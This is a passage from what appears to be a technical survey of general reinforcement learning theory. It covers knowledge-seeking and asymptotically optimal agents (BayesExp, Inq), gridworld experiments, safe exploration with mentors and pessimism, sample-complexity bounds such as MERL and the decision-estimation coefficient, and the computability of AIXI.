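The agent replaces the reward in the expectimax formula with this quantity. In the example, reading the notice yields log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while pulling an arm yields 0.08 bits on average, so the agent reads the notice first. In the lever problem with p = 0.05, pulling the lever yields 0.29 bits on average and the safe action yields none.

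Orseau's earlier versions, from 2011, instead sought percepts with low probability under the mixture. The *Shannon* agent uses the utility −log ξ(e | ha), and the *Square* agent uses −ξ(e | ha). In a deterministic environment, a percept can be improbable only because the agent is uncertain, so these agents also seek knowledge. But in a stochastic environment they can get stuck watching noise. A screen that shows one of 1,024 random symbols at each step gives the Shannon agent 10 bits of utility every time, even after the agent knows that the symbols are random and the information gain is zero.

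An agent's expected total information gain over its life is at most the entropy of its prior, a measure of its initial uncertainty. When nothing is left to learn, a knowledge-seeking agent is indifferent between all actions, even if one yields much more reward than the others.

### BayesExp

BayesExp, introduced by Lattimore and Hutter, adds knowledge-seeking to a Bayes-optimal policy. The agent compares the expected information gain of the best information-seeking policy with a threshold that falls toward zero over time. If the gain exceeds the threshold, the agent follows that policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. With a threshold of 1/t bits at step t, an agent in the lever problem with p = 0.05 starts exploring at step 4, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never explores.

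BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. If the prior has finite entropy, only a finite amount of information is available, so exploration becomes rare. When the agent is not exploring, it could learn little from any course of action, so its predictions about all of them are nearly accurate. However, the agent explores for a whole horizon each time, and its value can drop sharply when it starts exploring.

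### Inq and strong asymptotic optimality

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, removed this commitment. Their agent, Inq, considers *expeditions*, which are plans for m steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step it considers expeditions of every length m, including those that it could have started up to m−1 steps ago. It takes the next action of each such expedition with probability

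min{1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. The probability of each action in a three-step expedition is at most 1/36, so Inq completes a given expedition in this way with probability at most 1/46,656. Short expeditions are much more common. In the lever problem with p = 0.05 and η = 1, the one-step expedition alone gives Inq a 29% chance of pulling the lever at each step.

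The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal has three steps:

1. **Exploration fades.** If the probability of following some m-step expedition stayed above c at infinitely many steps, Inq would complete such expeditions with probability at least cᵐ each time. It would then expect to gain infinitely much information, which is impossible if the prior has finite entropy. Inq guarantees finite entropy by giving complex environments slightly less weight than AIXI does.
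2. **Predictions become accurate for every plan.** When the exploration probability goes to zero, so does the information gain of the best expedition, and therefore of every other plan of the same length. Since the weight of μ stays above zero, the predictions of ξ for each of these plans approach those of μ.
3. **The Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal.** With a bounded effective horizon, accurate predictions over a fixed number of steps give accurate values. Hence V∗(μ | h) is at most about V∗(ξ | h), which is close to the value of π_ξ in μ. Inq almost always follows π_ξ by then, so its own value is close to this as well.

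This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result, which covers only deterministic policies. Inq randomizes its choices, so it can keep testing forever while the probability of continuing any test and the resulting loss in value both go to zero.

The second step doesn't cover a horizon that grows over time, because the horizon may grow faster than the agent's predictions improve. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no policy with an unbounded horizon is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for this class, even if it uses randomness, so Inq is not computable for this class.

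### Experiments in gridworlds

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared several of these agents in small mazes. Their standard test was a 10-by-10 grid with one dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The penalty was 1 for moving onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agent could see only which adjacent tiles were walls. Each result was an average over 50 runs with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

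The agents planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates expectimax by sampling possible futures. They usually used 600 samples and looked six steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, six steps account for about 6% of the total discount weight, so the tested agents were much more short-sighted than those in the theorems.

Aslanides and colleagues used two classes. In the *location class*, which the earlier grid example used, only the dispenser's position is unknown. In the *Dirichlet class*, the agent must also learn the layout and the dispensers' number, positions and payout rates, and it models each tile separately.

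The Bayes-optimal agent largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps in both classes. In a 20-by-20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. It explored more of the maze with the Dirichlet class, but the effect on reward is unclear. Aslanides and colleagues write that it performed significantly better with this class, while *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) reports lower average reward, because the agent kept exploring after it found the only dispenser.

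Thompson sampling usually earned less than the Bayes-optimal agent, and Aslanides reports that none of 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. When the agent draws a nearby position for the dispenser, it goes there and waits for the rest of the phase, but if the position is more than six steps away, the planner finds no reward and gives the agent nothing useful to do. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead, because Thompson sampling plans for only one environment at a time.

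**Knowledge-seeking agents.** In one run with the Dirichlet class, the agent that maximizes information gain explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440 and ignored the dispenser. In the location class, the Shannon and Square agents stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because its random payouts were the only remaining source of improbable percepts. They also got stuck at a tile that produced random noise.

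The **minimum description length agent** acts as if the simplest environment it has not ruled out were true. In these experiments, "simple" meant that the dispenser was close to the start. The agent did well in a deterministic maze where the true environment was one of the simplest, but failed in a stochastic maze.

These experiments are early evidence. They don't include results for BayesExp or optimistic agents, and most of the scores appear only as curves. Cohen and colleagues tested Inq two years later with the same software and similar settings. It did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10-by-10 grid. In a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. But exploring such a grid well only requires visiting new tiles, not the long and precise expeditions for which Inq was designed. Kim and Lee's 2026 tests of AIQI also used only a small grid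 and simple games.

### Why trying everything is dangerous

None of these mazes contained traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that in a dangerous world the search for asymptotic optimality is itself the problem. Their theorem assumes that the class contains all computable environments and that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. For a strongly optimal agent, the argument is:

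1. Suppose the agent tries some computable course of action only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
2. In another computable environment, everything is the same up to the last attempt, but one more attempt leads to a reward of 1 forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, it keeps missing a value of 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
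4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often, including those that could destroy it.

If each dangerous attempt destroys the agent with probability 0.01, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent acting in the real world that can no longer harm itself has probably lost most of its abilities. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents and opportunities that recur with a positive frequency. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even if the assumption about the agent's value is false.

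Asymptotic optimality does not account for such permanent damage. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it may stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

The theorem depends on how broad the class is. If an action is fatal in every environment in M, the agent can be asymptotically optimal without ever taking it, but the designer must know the dangers in advance to choose such a class. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the agent survives. An optimistic agent with a narrow class may do worse than the theorem requires, since it pulls the lever at the first step in the trap version.

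### Exploring with a mentor

One remedy is to leave exploration to a mentor who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed the agent Mentee, which follows the Bayes-optimal policy except when it defers to the mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. With a bounded horizon, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as that of the mentor's policy.

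The experiments with Mentee used 10-by-10 grids where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it asked for help in 6.7% of steps.

However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. In the trap version of the lever, suppose the safe environment ν₁ has weight 0.6 and the mentor always plays safe. Whenever Mentee acts on its own, it pulls the lever, because ν₁'s weight is above 1/2. If the lever leads into the trap, the mentor's policy also has value 0 from then on, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may destroy itself while not exploring.

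### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reduce this risk by reversing the optimistic rule. Their agent considers the most probable environments, adding them in order until their combined posterior weight exceeds a chosen level β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. With β = 0.95, the agent in the trap example considers both environments. Pulling is worth 0 in the worst case and playing safe is worth 0.5, so it plays safe. With β = 0.5, it considers only ν₁ and pulls.

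A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. It samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. The mentor chooses the next action if the modeled policy's value in the sampled environment sufficiently exceeds the agent's worst-case value, or if that worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

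The additional guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a copy of the true environment in which every reward is 0 after E happens. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1−β)/w(μ_E).

As long as μ_E is among the environments the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another action or asks the mentor. The environment μ_E resembles the punishing environments behind the dogmatic prior, but here its effect is intentional. The designer doesn't need to know how to describe E if the class contains μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it does for events that a program can detect within the computing limits that define the class.

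The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ_E) is 2⁻²⁰, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within about 10⁻⁸ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action at first, which can greatly raise the weight of the true environment. The guarantee doesn't prevent the mentor from causing E, or the agent from repeating E afterward. They have an efficient algorithm for the agent only when the class of environments is very simple.

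Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) also relies on a mentor but is meant to outperform the mentor. Cohen and Hutter report that Kosoy proved a regret bound for MDPs with traps, assuming a finite class that contains the true environment. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes the reward lost in an avoidable trap. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, and the mentor must always have some chance of choosing the best action. So a mentor who never pulls the lever would not be good enough if the lever is safe. The rule also depends on states recurring, but Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

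## Sample complexity over finite and compact classes

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how many errors an agent makes while learning, but a sample-complexity bound does. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) counts an error at every step where the agent's loss, V∗(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h), is more than ε. A policy has sample complexity Λ for a class M if, in every environment in M, the probability that it makes more than Λ errors is less than δ. Such a result is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. Like the bound for optimistic agents, it doesn't limit when the errors occur.

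As with asymptotic optimality, steps spent in a trap don't count as errors, because the loss compares the agent with the best policy from its current history. In the trap version of the lever, an agent that pulls at the first step makes only one error if the trap is real, while an agent that always takes the safe action makes infinitely many if the lever gives the higher reward. The criterion therefore favors pulling, however likely the trap is.

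In some classes, an agent can minimize its errors by entering a known trap, because it then has nothing left to learn. Lattimore and colleagues regard this as a failure of the criterion.

### The MERL algorithm

Lattimore and colleagues designed MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm for any finite class of N environments, which can have unlimited memory. They don't normalize values, so values and ε are on a scale from 0 to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 therefore corresponds to a normalized loss of 0.01.

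MERL keeps a list of plausible environments, which at first contains all N, and works as follows:

1. For every policy that is optimal in some listed environment, it calculates the policy's value over the next d steps in each listed environment. It then finds the policy and the two environments with the largest difference in value, Δ.
2. If Δ is more than ε/4, it explores by following that policy for d steps, where d = ln(8/((1−γ)ε))/(1−γ). This is 67 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.
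3. Otherwise, it takes one action of the policy that is optimal in the first environment on the list, and returns to step 1.
4. After exploring, it compares the discounted return R that it received with the two predictions. The environment with the higher prediction gets the score (1−γ)(prediction − R), and the one with the lower prediction gets (1−γ)(R − prediction).
5. It removes an environment when the sum of its scores over E explorations reaches √(2E ln(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ. It keeps separate sums for explorations with large and small Δ.

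In a small MDP, an agent can visit the same state many times and count what happens next. In a general environment, histories never recur, so the agent observes what follows each one at most once. The algorithm therefore compares predicted returns with received returns, and it can add up the differences over many different histories.

The true environment's scores average zero, so it probably stays on the list. While it does, the two predictions lie on either side of the true value, and at least one of them is off by ε/8 or more. Suppose two environments predict returns of 7 and 3 in every exploration, and the second is right. The first environment's score then grows by 0.4 per exploration on average. With N = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, MERL removes it after about 220 explorations. If the predictions differ by only 0.025, the smallest difference that MERL explores, removal takes about 9 million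 explorations.

When MERL isn't exploring, any policy that is optimal in one of the listed environments has nearly the same value in all of them. As in the proof for Thompson sampling, such a policy is then nearly optimal in the true environment. Its loss is at most 5ε/8: ε/4 for each of the two approximations in that proof and ε/8 for ignoring rewards after d steps. The agent can still make an error by this measure if it is likely to start exploring soon. This can't happen often, because a high chance of exploring soon leads to actual explorations, which are limited in number.

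### Upper and lower bounds

Apart from logarithmic factors, MERL's sample complexity is at most of order

N / (ε²(1−γ)³).

Each of the N environments may require about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) explorations of about 1/(1−γ) steps each, for a total of about N/(ε²(1−γ)³) steps. For N = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this total is 10⁶. A normalized loss of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1, which reduces the total to 10⁴.

The constants are very large. The full bound includes a factor of 2¹⁶ and the square of a logarithm, which is about 890 in this example. With δ = 0.05, the bound allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ errors. This is a worst-case limit, so the actual number may be much lower, but the bound guarantees nothing about the agent's performance within its first effective horizon of 44 steps.

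*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) reduced the bound with a version of BayesExp for finite classes. The agent starts with equal weights on all environments. It explores when some plausible environment's predictions for the next d steps differ enough from the mixture's, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. It adds up the squared differences for each environment and discards the environment when the total exceeds ln(4N/δ²), which is 9.7 in the example. The new bound is about 27 billion errors, roughly 140,000 times lower than MERL's.

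BayesExp also uses more of the data. MERL does not use observations and evaluates only two environments per exploration, while BayesExp compares whole percepts and updates every counter. BayesExp benefits when environments are easy to tell apart. For example, suppose γ = 0 and one of ten arms succeeds 50% of the time and the others 20%. A bound for this case allows about 3,300 errors, whereas the general bound allows 4 million at ε = 0.1.

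No algorithm can improve much on these bounds for every class. Lattimore and colleagues describe N small MDPs with N actions, where a different action is slightly better in each MDP. Detecting these small differences takes about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) trials per action. They conclude that every algorithm has a sample complexity of at least order N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(1/δ) in this class.

Lattimore and Hutter found a class with only two actions that is at least as hard. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 with a probability slightly above 1/2 until some unknown time, and slightly below 1/2 afterward. The change can happen at any of N times, spaced far apart. The agent has to test the second action again at each of these times, and to be right every time it needs about log(N/δ)/ε² tests at each one, ignoring the discount factor. The lower bound therefore grows as N log N. It differs from the upper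 bound for BayesExp only by a factor of log(1/(ε(1−γ))).

### Compact and non-compact classes

A similar guarantee holds for an infinite class if a finite number of environments can approximate all its members. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference, over all policies and histories, between a policy's value in one and its value in the other. If M is compact under this distance, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. A modified MERL keeps scores for each ball, using the member that best fits the returns, and removes whole balls. Its bound is the same as before, except that N is the number of balls and only losses above 2ε count.

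For example, suppose the agent chooses between a safe action and an arm with an unknown success rate between 0 and 1. If two success rates are close enough, every policy has nearly the same value under both, so a finite number of balls covers the class for any radius. Success rates of 0.5 and 0.501 were as far apart as possible under the distance between predictions of the whole future, but here discounting makes their difference small because it takes many pulls to tell them apart.

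The number of balls can still be enormous. An MDP with ten states and four actions has 360 free transition probabilities. A grid with ten values for each probability contains up to 10³⁶⁰ environments, and a bound proportional to that number is useless. Lattimore and colleagues note that the true sample complexity of finite MDPs grows at most with the square of the number of states. MERL's bound is much larger because it does not account for one observed transition being evidence about many environments.

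For some non-compact classes, such as the class of all computable environments, no agent has a finite bound on sample complexity. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit, and the class contains every sequence with finitely many ones. An agent that always guesses 0 makes finitely many errors on each sequence, so it is asymptotically optimal. But for any deterministic way of guessing and any number n, the class contains a sequence that makes the first n guesses wrong, so no finite limit on the number of errors holds for the whole class.

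A non-compact class can still have a sample complexity bound. In an earlier example, the lever starts to give reward at an unknown step k or never. This class isn't compact, but an agent can pull the lever with probability 0.01 at each step until a pull gives reward. If the lever never gives reward, this lowers normalized value by only 0.005. If it starts to, the agent discovers this within 300 steps of the change with 95% probability, however large k is.

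### Why the bound grows with N

Prediction is much easier than control in a large class, because each percept can test every candidate. Suppose an agent has to predict a bit sequence that is one of 1,024 candidates. If it always predicts the next bit that appears in most of the remaining candidates, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. But if the agent has to find the one arm out of 1,024 that gives a reward, each failed pull rules out only one candidate, and it may need 1,023 failures.

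The analysis of BayesExp contains both a logarithmic and a linear rate in N. For a fixed policy, the squared differences between the predictions of the mixture and the true environment sum to at most log N plus a term for the confidence level. But learning to act well may require a separate set of experiments for each wrong environment, so N counters may have to reach their limits one after another.

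The class size matters much less if one experiment can rule out many environments. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of how much reward an agent gives up to run such experiments. In their setting, the agent makes a decision π in each of T rounds and receives a reward and an observation. A decision can be a single action or a policy for a whole episode. Every round starts afresh, whereas MERL runs on a single history that cannot be repeated.

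Their measure is the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Let ν̂ be the agent's current estimate of the environment and let p be a probability distribution over decisions. In the notation used here, the coefficient is

dec_λ(M, ν̂) = min_p max_{ν∈M} E_{π∼p}[V∗(ν) − V(π, ν) − λ · D²(ν(π), ν̂(π))].

The first two terms give the regret of decision π in environment ν. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the distributions of percepts under π differ between ν and ν̂. The parameter λ, which Foster and colleagues write as γ, sets how much regret the agent accepts in exchange for information. The coefficient is small if the agent can choose decisions that, in every environment where they lead to high regret, also produce percepts that reveal the estimate is wrong.

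The corresponding algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, has three steps per round:

1. It estimates the environment from all the data so far.
2. It finds the distribution p that attains the minimum for this estimate.
3. It draws a decision from p and adds the result to its data.

By the definition of the coefficient, the expected regret in each round is at most dec_λ plus λ times the squared error of the estimate. Over T rounds, this gives

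regret ≤ T · dec_λ + λ · (total estimation error),

where dec_λ now stands for the largest value of the coefficient over the possible estimates. For a finite class, the total estimation error is at most of order log N, as *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) explains.

For a bandit with A arms, the coefficient is of order A/λ, and choosing the best λ gives regret of order √(A · T · log N). If A is fixed, increasing N from 10 to a million raises this bound by a factor of about 2.4, while MERL's leading term increases 100,000-fold. In the class with N actions, A equals N, so the bound also grows with N through the number of arms, because the agent has to try each one. The class with two actions doesn't fit this setting because the better action changes over time.

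A logarithmic estimation error helps only if the coefficient is also small. For bandits whose rewards depend on d features through a simple threshold function, Foster and colleagues derive a lower bound that grows as 2ᵈ, which is over a million for d = 20. For ordinary bandits and finite MDPs, their lower bounds match the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors and factors of the episode length. For bandits with linear rewards, their lower bound of √(dT) is smaller than the best possible rate of d√T.

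### What the coefficient leaves open

The difference in the linear case comes from the estimation error, which appears in the upper bound but not in the lower one. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) attributes this to the lower bound's proof, which compares two environments at a time and so can't account for how many alternatives the agent has to tell apart. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* (2025) discusses a newer approach that tracks how much information the agent has gained, but notes that work on this approach doesn't show how to bound that information when the agent chooses its own data. The gap is smaller for some problems. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) proves that when the class is convex and the agent only has to estimate one bounded number that is linear in the environment, the coefficient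 determines the best possible accuracy up to logarithmic factors.

Most of these lower bounds also concern average regret, whereas a PAC bound must hold with probability 1−δ. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) derives lower bounds with explicit dependence on δ, and *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) obtains such bounds without using the coefficient. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) studies an agent's worst outcomes when the environment is drawn from a prior. This is closer to the Bayesian standard than a worst case over environments.

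Other researchers have changed what the agent has to model. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) improves the regret bounds for agents that learn values without a model of the environment, but leaves the fundamental limits of such learning open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) adapts the coefficient to robust decision making, where its upper and lower bounds are further apart than in the original setting. In one case the upper bound, ignoring estimation error, grows as T^(3/4), while the lower bound grows as T^(1/2).

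*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) starts from a class of policies instead of environments and doesn't assume that the class contains an optimal policy. In supervised learning, where the learner doesn't choose its data, a single number called the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable. Li finds that in reinforcement learning, learnability depends on how the agent can interact with the environment, for example whether it can return to earlier states. As with MERL, much of the difficulty comes from large state spaces in which the agent may never see the same state twice.

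### Why Bayes-optimal policies fail worst-case bounds

A Bayes-optimal policy may have no finite sample complexity even in a two-armed bandit. In an earlier example, an agent with a uniform prior had at least a 19% chance of abandoning an arm with a success rate of 0.9 for a sure reward of 0.65. If it does, it makes an error at every later step, so no finite bound on the number of errors holds for any δ below 0.19.

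Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, showed that this failure is general. They considered algorithms that add a bonus to an action's estimated value and reduce the bonus as the number n of trials grows. If the bonus is at most β/nᵖ for some p above 1/2, there is an MDP in which the algorithm has at least a 15% chance of making infinitely many errors.

The proof uses an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and a known arm that always gives slightly less than 3/4. After n pulls, the first arm's average reward typically differs from 3/4 by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A bonus that shrinks faster than this eventually becomes too small to offset a typical shortfall in the average. With a bonus of 1/n and a known arm that gives 0.703, there is about a 15% chance that the first arm's average plus bonus is below 0.703 after 22 pulls. If that happens,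 the agent takes the known arm forever and loses 0.047 per step on average.

The Bayes-optimal policy behaves as if it had a bonus of this kind. In an MDP with Dirichlet counts, one more observation of an action with total count n changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1+n) in total. Kolter and Ng show that if the agent plans H steps ahead, a bonus of 2H²/(1+n) for each action covers the reward it can gain by updating its beliefs. This bonus shrinks as 1/n, which is too fast for a worst-case guarantee.

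The same calculation leads to a practical approximation, Kolter and Ng's Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), which adds β/(1+n) to the reward of each action and solves the MDP with the average transition probabilities. BEB keeps beliefs fixed while planning, so it avoids the growing tree of belief states. In the machine example with two steps left, β = 2H² = 8 gives a bonus of 2.67 for the new setting and 0.36 for the old one, so BEB tries the new setting first. The bonus for the new setting is larger than the total reward available, which shows how conservative the theoretical value of β is.

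With β = 2H², BEB's value is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about

|S| · |A| · H⁶/ε² · log(|S||A|/δ)

steps, up to a constant and with probability at least 1−δ. The number of steps is therefore polynomial in the size of the problem. Kolter and Ng compare this with a typical bound of |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³ for algorithms that must approach the true optimum in every MDP. With ten states and ε = 0.1, BEB's bound is 100 times lower, apart from logarithms and constants. But the two results measure different things. BEB's guarantee compares values under the agent's current beliefs, so an agent that has wrongly abandoned the better arm can still satisfy it.

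Kolter and Ng tested BEB on a chain of five states with two actions and a horizon of six steps. Averaged over 500 trials, BEB collected more reward than an algorithm with a bonus of β/√n, which explores longer and, unlike BEB, has a worst-case guarantee. Both algorithms used β = 2.5, the best of the values tried, although the theorem for BEB requires 72. Settling on an inferior policy was not a serious problem for BEB in this small test, but a strong, incorrect prior over the transitions reduced its reward.

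## Computability and complexity of Bayes-optimal policies

The guarantees so far assume that the agent can compute its policy, however long this takes. Whether any program can compute it depends on the class of environments, the horizon and the accuracy required. Even if a program exists, its running time may grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Finite classes and exact ties

Suppose the class is finite, each environment's probabilities are computable, and the agent looks m steps ahead. Expectimax then finishes after about (|A||E|)^m evaluations, where |A| and |E| are the numbers of actions and percepts. With two actions and two percepts, this is about a million evaluations for 10 steps and a trillion for 20.

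Expectimax may fail to identify an optimal action because it has to compare real numbers. A real number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. Good enough approximations eventually show which of two different computable numbers is larger, but if the numbers are equal, every approximation leaves room for a small difference. If all probabilities, rewards and discount weights are known fractions, exact arithmetic can detect ties and the problem doesn't arise.

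The agent may choose either action in a tie, but this doesn't help if it can't tell a tie from a tiny difference. Suppose an environment first shows the agent a number that encodes a program q. The agent then chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If q never halts, p = 0.5. If q halts after k steps, p is 0.5 + 2^(−k−1) when q outputs 1 and 0.5 − 2^(−k−1) when q outputs 0. The environment is computable because running q for n steps determines p to within 2^(−n−1).

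No program can choose optimally for every q. If a program π did, we could write a program q that runs π on q's own number, then outputs 0 if π pulls the lever and 1 if π plays safe. For this q, π would make the wrong choice.

A program can still compute an ε-optimal policy, whose value is always within ε of the optimum, by approximating each action's value closely enough. At γ = 0.9, a loss of δ in every decision adds up to at most 10δ, so approximating each action's value to within ε/20 is enough.

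For any fixed finite horizon there are only finitely many histories, so a program could contain a table of optimal actions. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) therefore treat the horizon as an input. Because of ties between actions, no single program can find the right table for every horizon.

### Infinite horizons and countable classes

An infinite horizon adds little difficulty if the discount weights are computable, because the agent can ignore rewards beyond its effective horizon. With two actions, two percepts and γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.01 requires planning 44 steps ahead, which takes about 3 × 10²⁶ evaluations, so the policy is computable in principle but not in practice.

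A countable class is also manageable if a program can list its environments and their prior weights, as it can for the class of all ergodic MDPs with rational transition probabilities. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first 20 environments hold all but about a millionth of the total weight. The agent needs more environments after a history that was unlikely under the mixture, but always finitely many.

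The class of all computable environments is different. Leike and Hutter showed that no program computes AIXI's policy, whatever universal machine defines the prior. The proof works for any class that contains all computable environments:

1. Suppose a program computes a Bayes-optimal policy. Let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows this policy and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. A program for μ can simulate the policy, so μ is computable and has positive prior weight.
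2. In μ, the Bayes-optimal agent receives 0 forever, so its estimate of its own value goes to zero.
3. As in Orseau's argument, a deviation is always worth at least w(μ) in the mixture. This eventually exceeds the agent's estimate for its own policy, which contradicts Bayes-optimality.

The argument doesn't rule out a computable ε-optimal policy. If w(μ) is less than ε, such a policy may ignore μ altogether.

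### AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by how far they are from being computable. Whether a program halts is a Σ₁ question because it has the form "there is a k such that …", followed by a condition that a program can check, in this case that the program stops within k steps. Running the program confirms that it halts if it does, but we may never find out if it doesn't. The opposite question, whether the program runs forever, is Π₁. Whether it halts on every input is Π₂, because the question has the form "for every i there is a k such that …". Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level.

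Problems that are both Σₙ and Πₙ form the level Δₙ. The computable problems are Δ₁. The Δ₂ problems are *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though we may never know that it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy.

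Exact ties illustrate the difference between computable (Δ₁) and limit-computable (Δ₂) policies. When an agent chooses between two actions with computable values, a program can guess the first action and switch if its approximations show that the second is better. It changes its guess at most once, so the optimal policy is limit computable even if it is not computable.

Even AIXI's predictions are only limit computable, meaning that a program can output a sequence of guesses that converges to them. A program can approximate the probability that ξ assigns to a history from below, but predicting the next percept requires dividing one such probability by another, and this ratio can go up or down as both approximations rise. Leike showed that AIXI's optimal value and some ε-optimal policy are also limit computable. An exactly optimal policy also requires breaking ties between values that are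 only limit computable, which raises the upper bound to Δ₃.

For some universal machines, even ε-optimal AIXI must solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves like ξ until the observations spell out the number of a program. From then on, one action gives reward 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. They choose a prior that gives ν a weight of 0.8 and ξ a weight of 0.2. The right action is better by at least 0.5 in ν, which is an advantage of at least 0.4 after weighting. ξ can offset at most 0.2 of this, so any policy that is always within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose correctly for every program.

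These bounds leave a gap for exactly optimal AIXI. The upper bound is Δ₃, but the lower bound establishes only that the policy can be as hard as the halting problem, which is limit computable (Δ₂). Leike and Hutter prove a stronger lower bound, Π₂-hardness, for optimal policies in a specially constructed environment.

They also prove it for AIXI under a different definition of value. The expectimax formula and the one-step recursion given earlier agree if the environment never ends, but AIXI's class includes environments that can end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. The first action has the higher value under the recursion, but the second does under the formula, which counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Under the formula, even ε-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for some universal machines.

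Removing the programs that stop producing output doesn't solve this problem. For sequence prediction, Leike showed that a mixture over only the programs that run forever can fail to be limit computable, because those programs are so hard to identify. He also constructed a limit-computable version of BayesExp that remains weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Planning with a known list of models

For a finite list of fully specified MDPs, the question is how much time planning takes, not whether it is computable. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of the input, and in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. The complete problems of a class are its hardest. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE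 are all different, but nobody has proved it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in a single known MDP is P-complete. An algorithm can therefore solve it in polynomial time, but running many processors in parallel probably can't make it much faster. With partial observability, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon. It is in PSPACE because expectimax can examine one branch of the tree at a time, storing only its current position and the best values so far.

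A list of MDPs with a prior lies between these two cases, because the agent sees the physical state but not which MDP is true. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) studied this problem for wildlife management in *MOMDPs* and called it a hidden-model MDP. They proved that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given value over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as it is for general POMDPs, even though the hidden part never changes.

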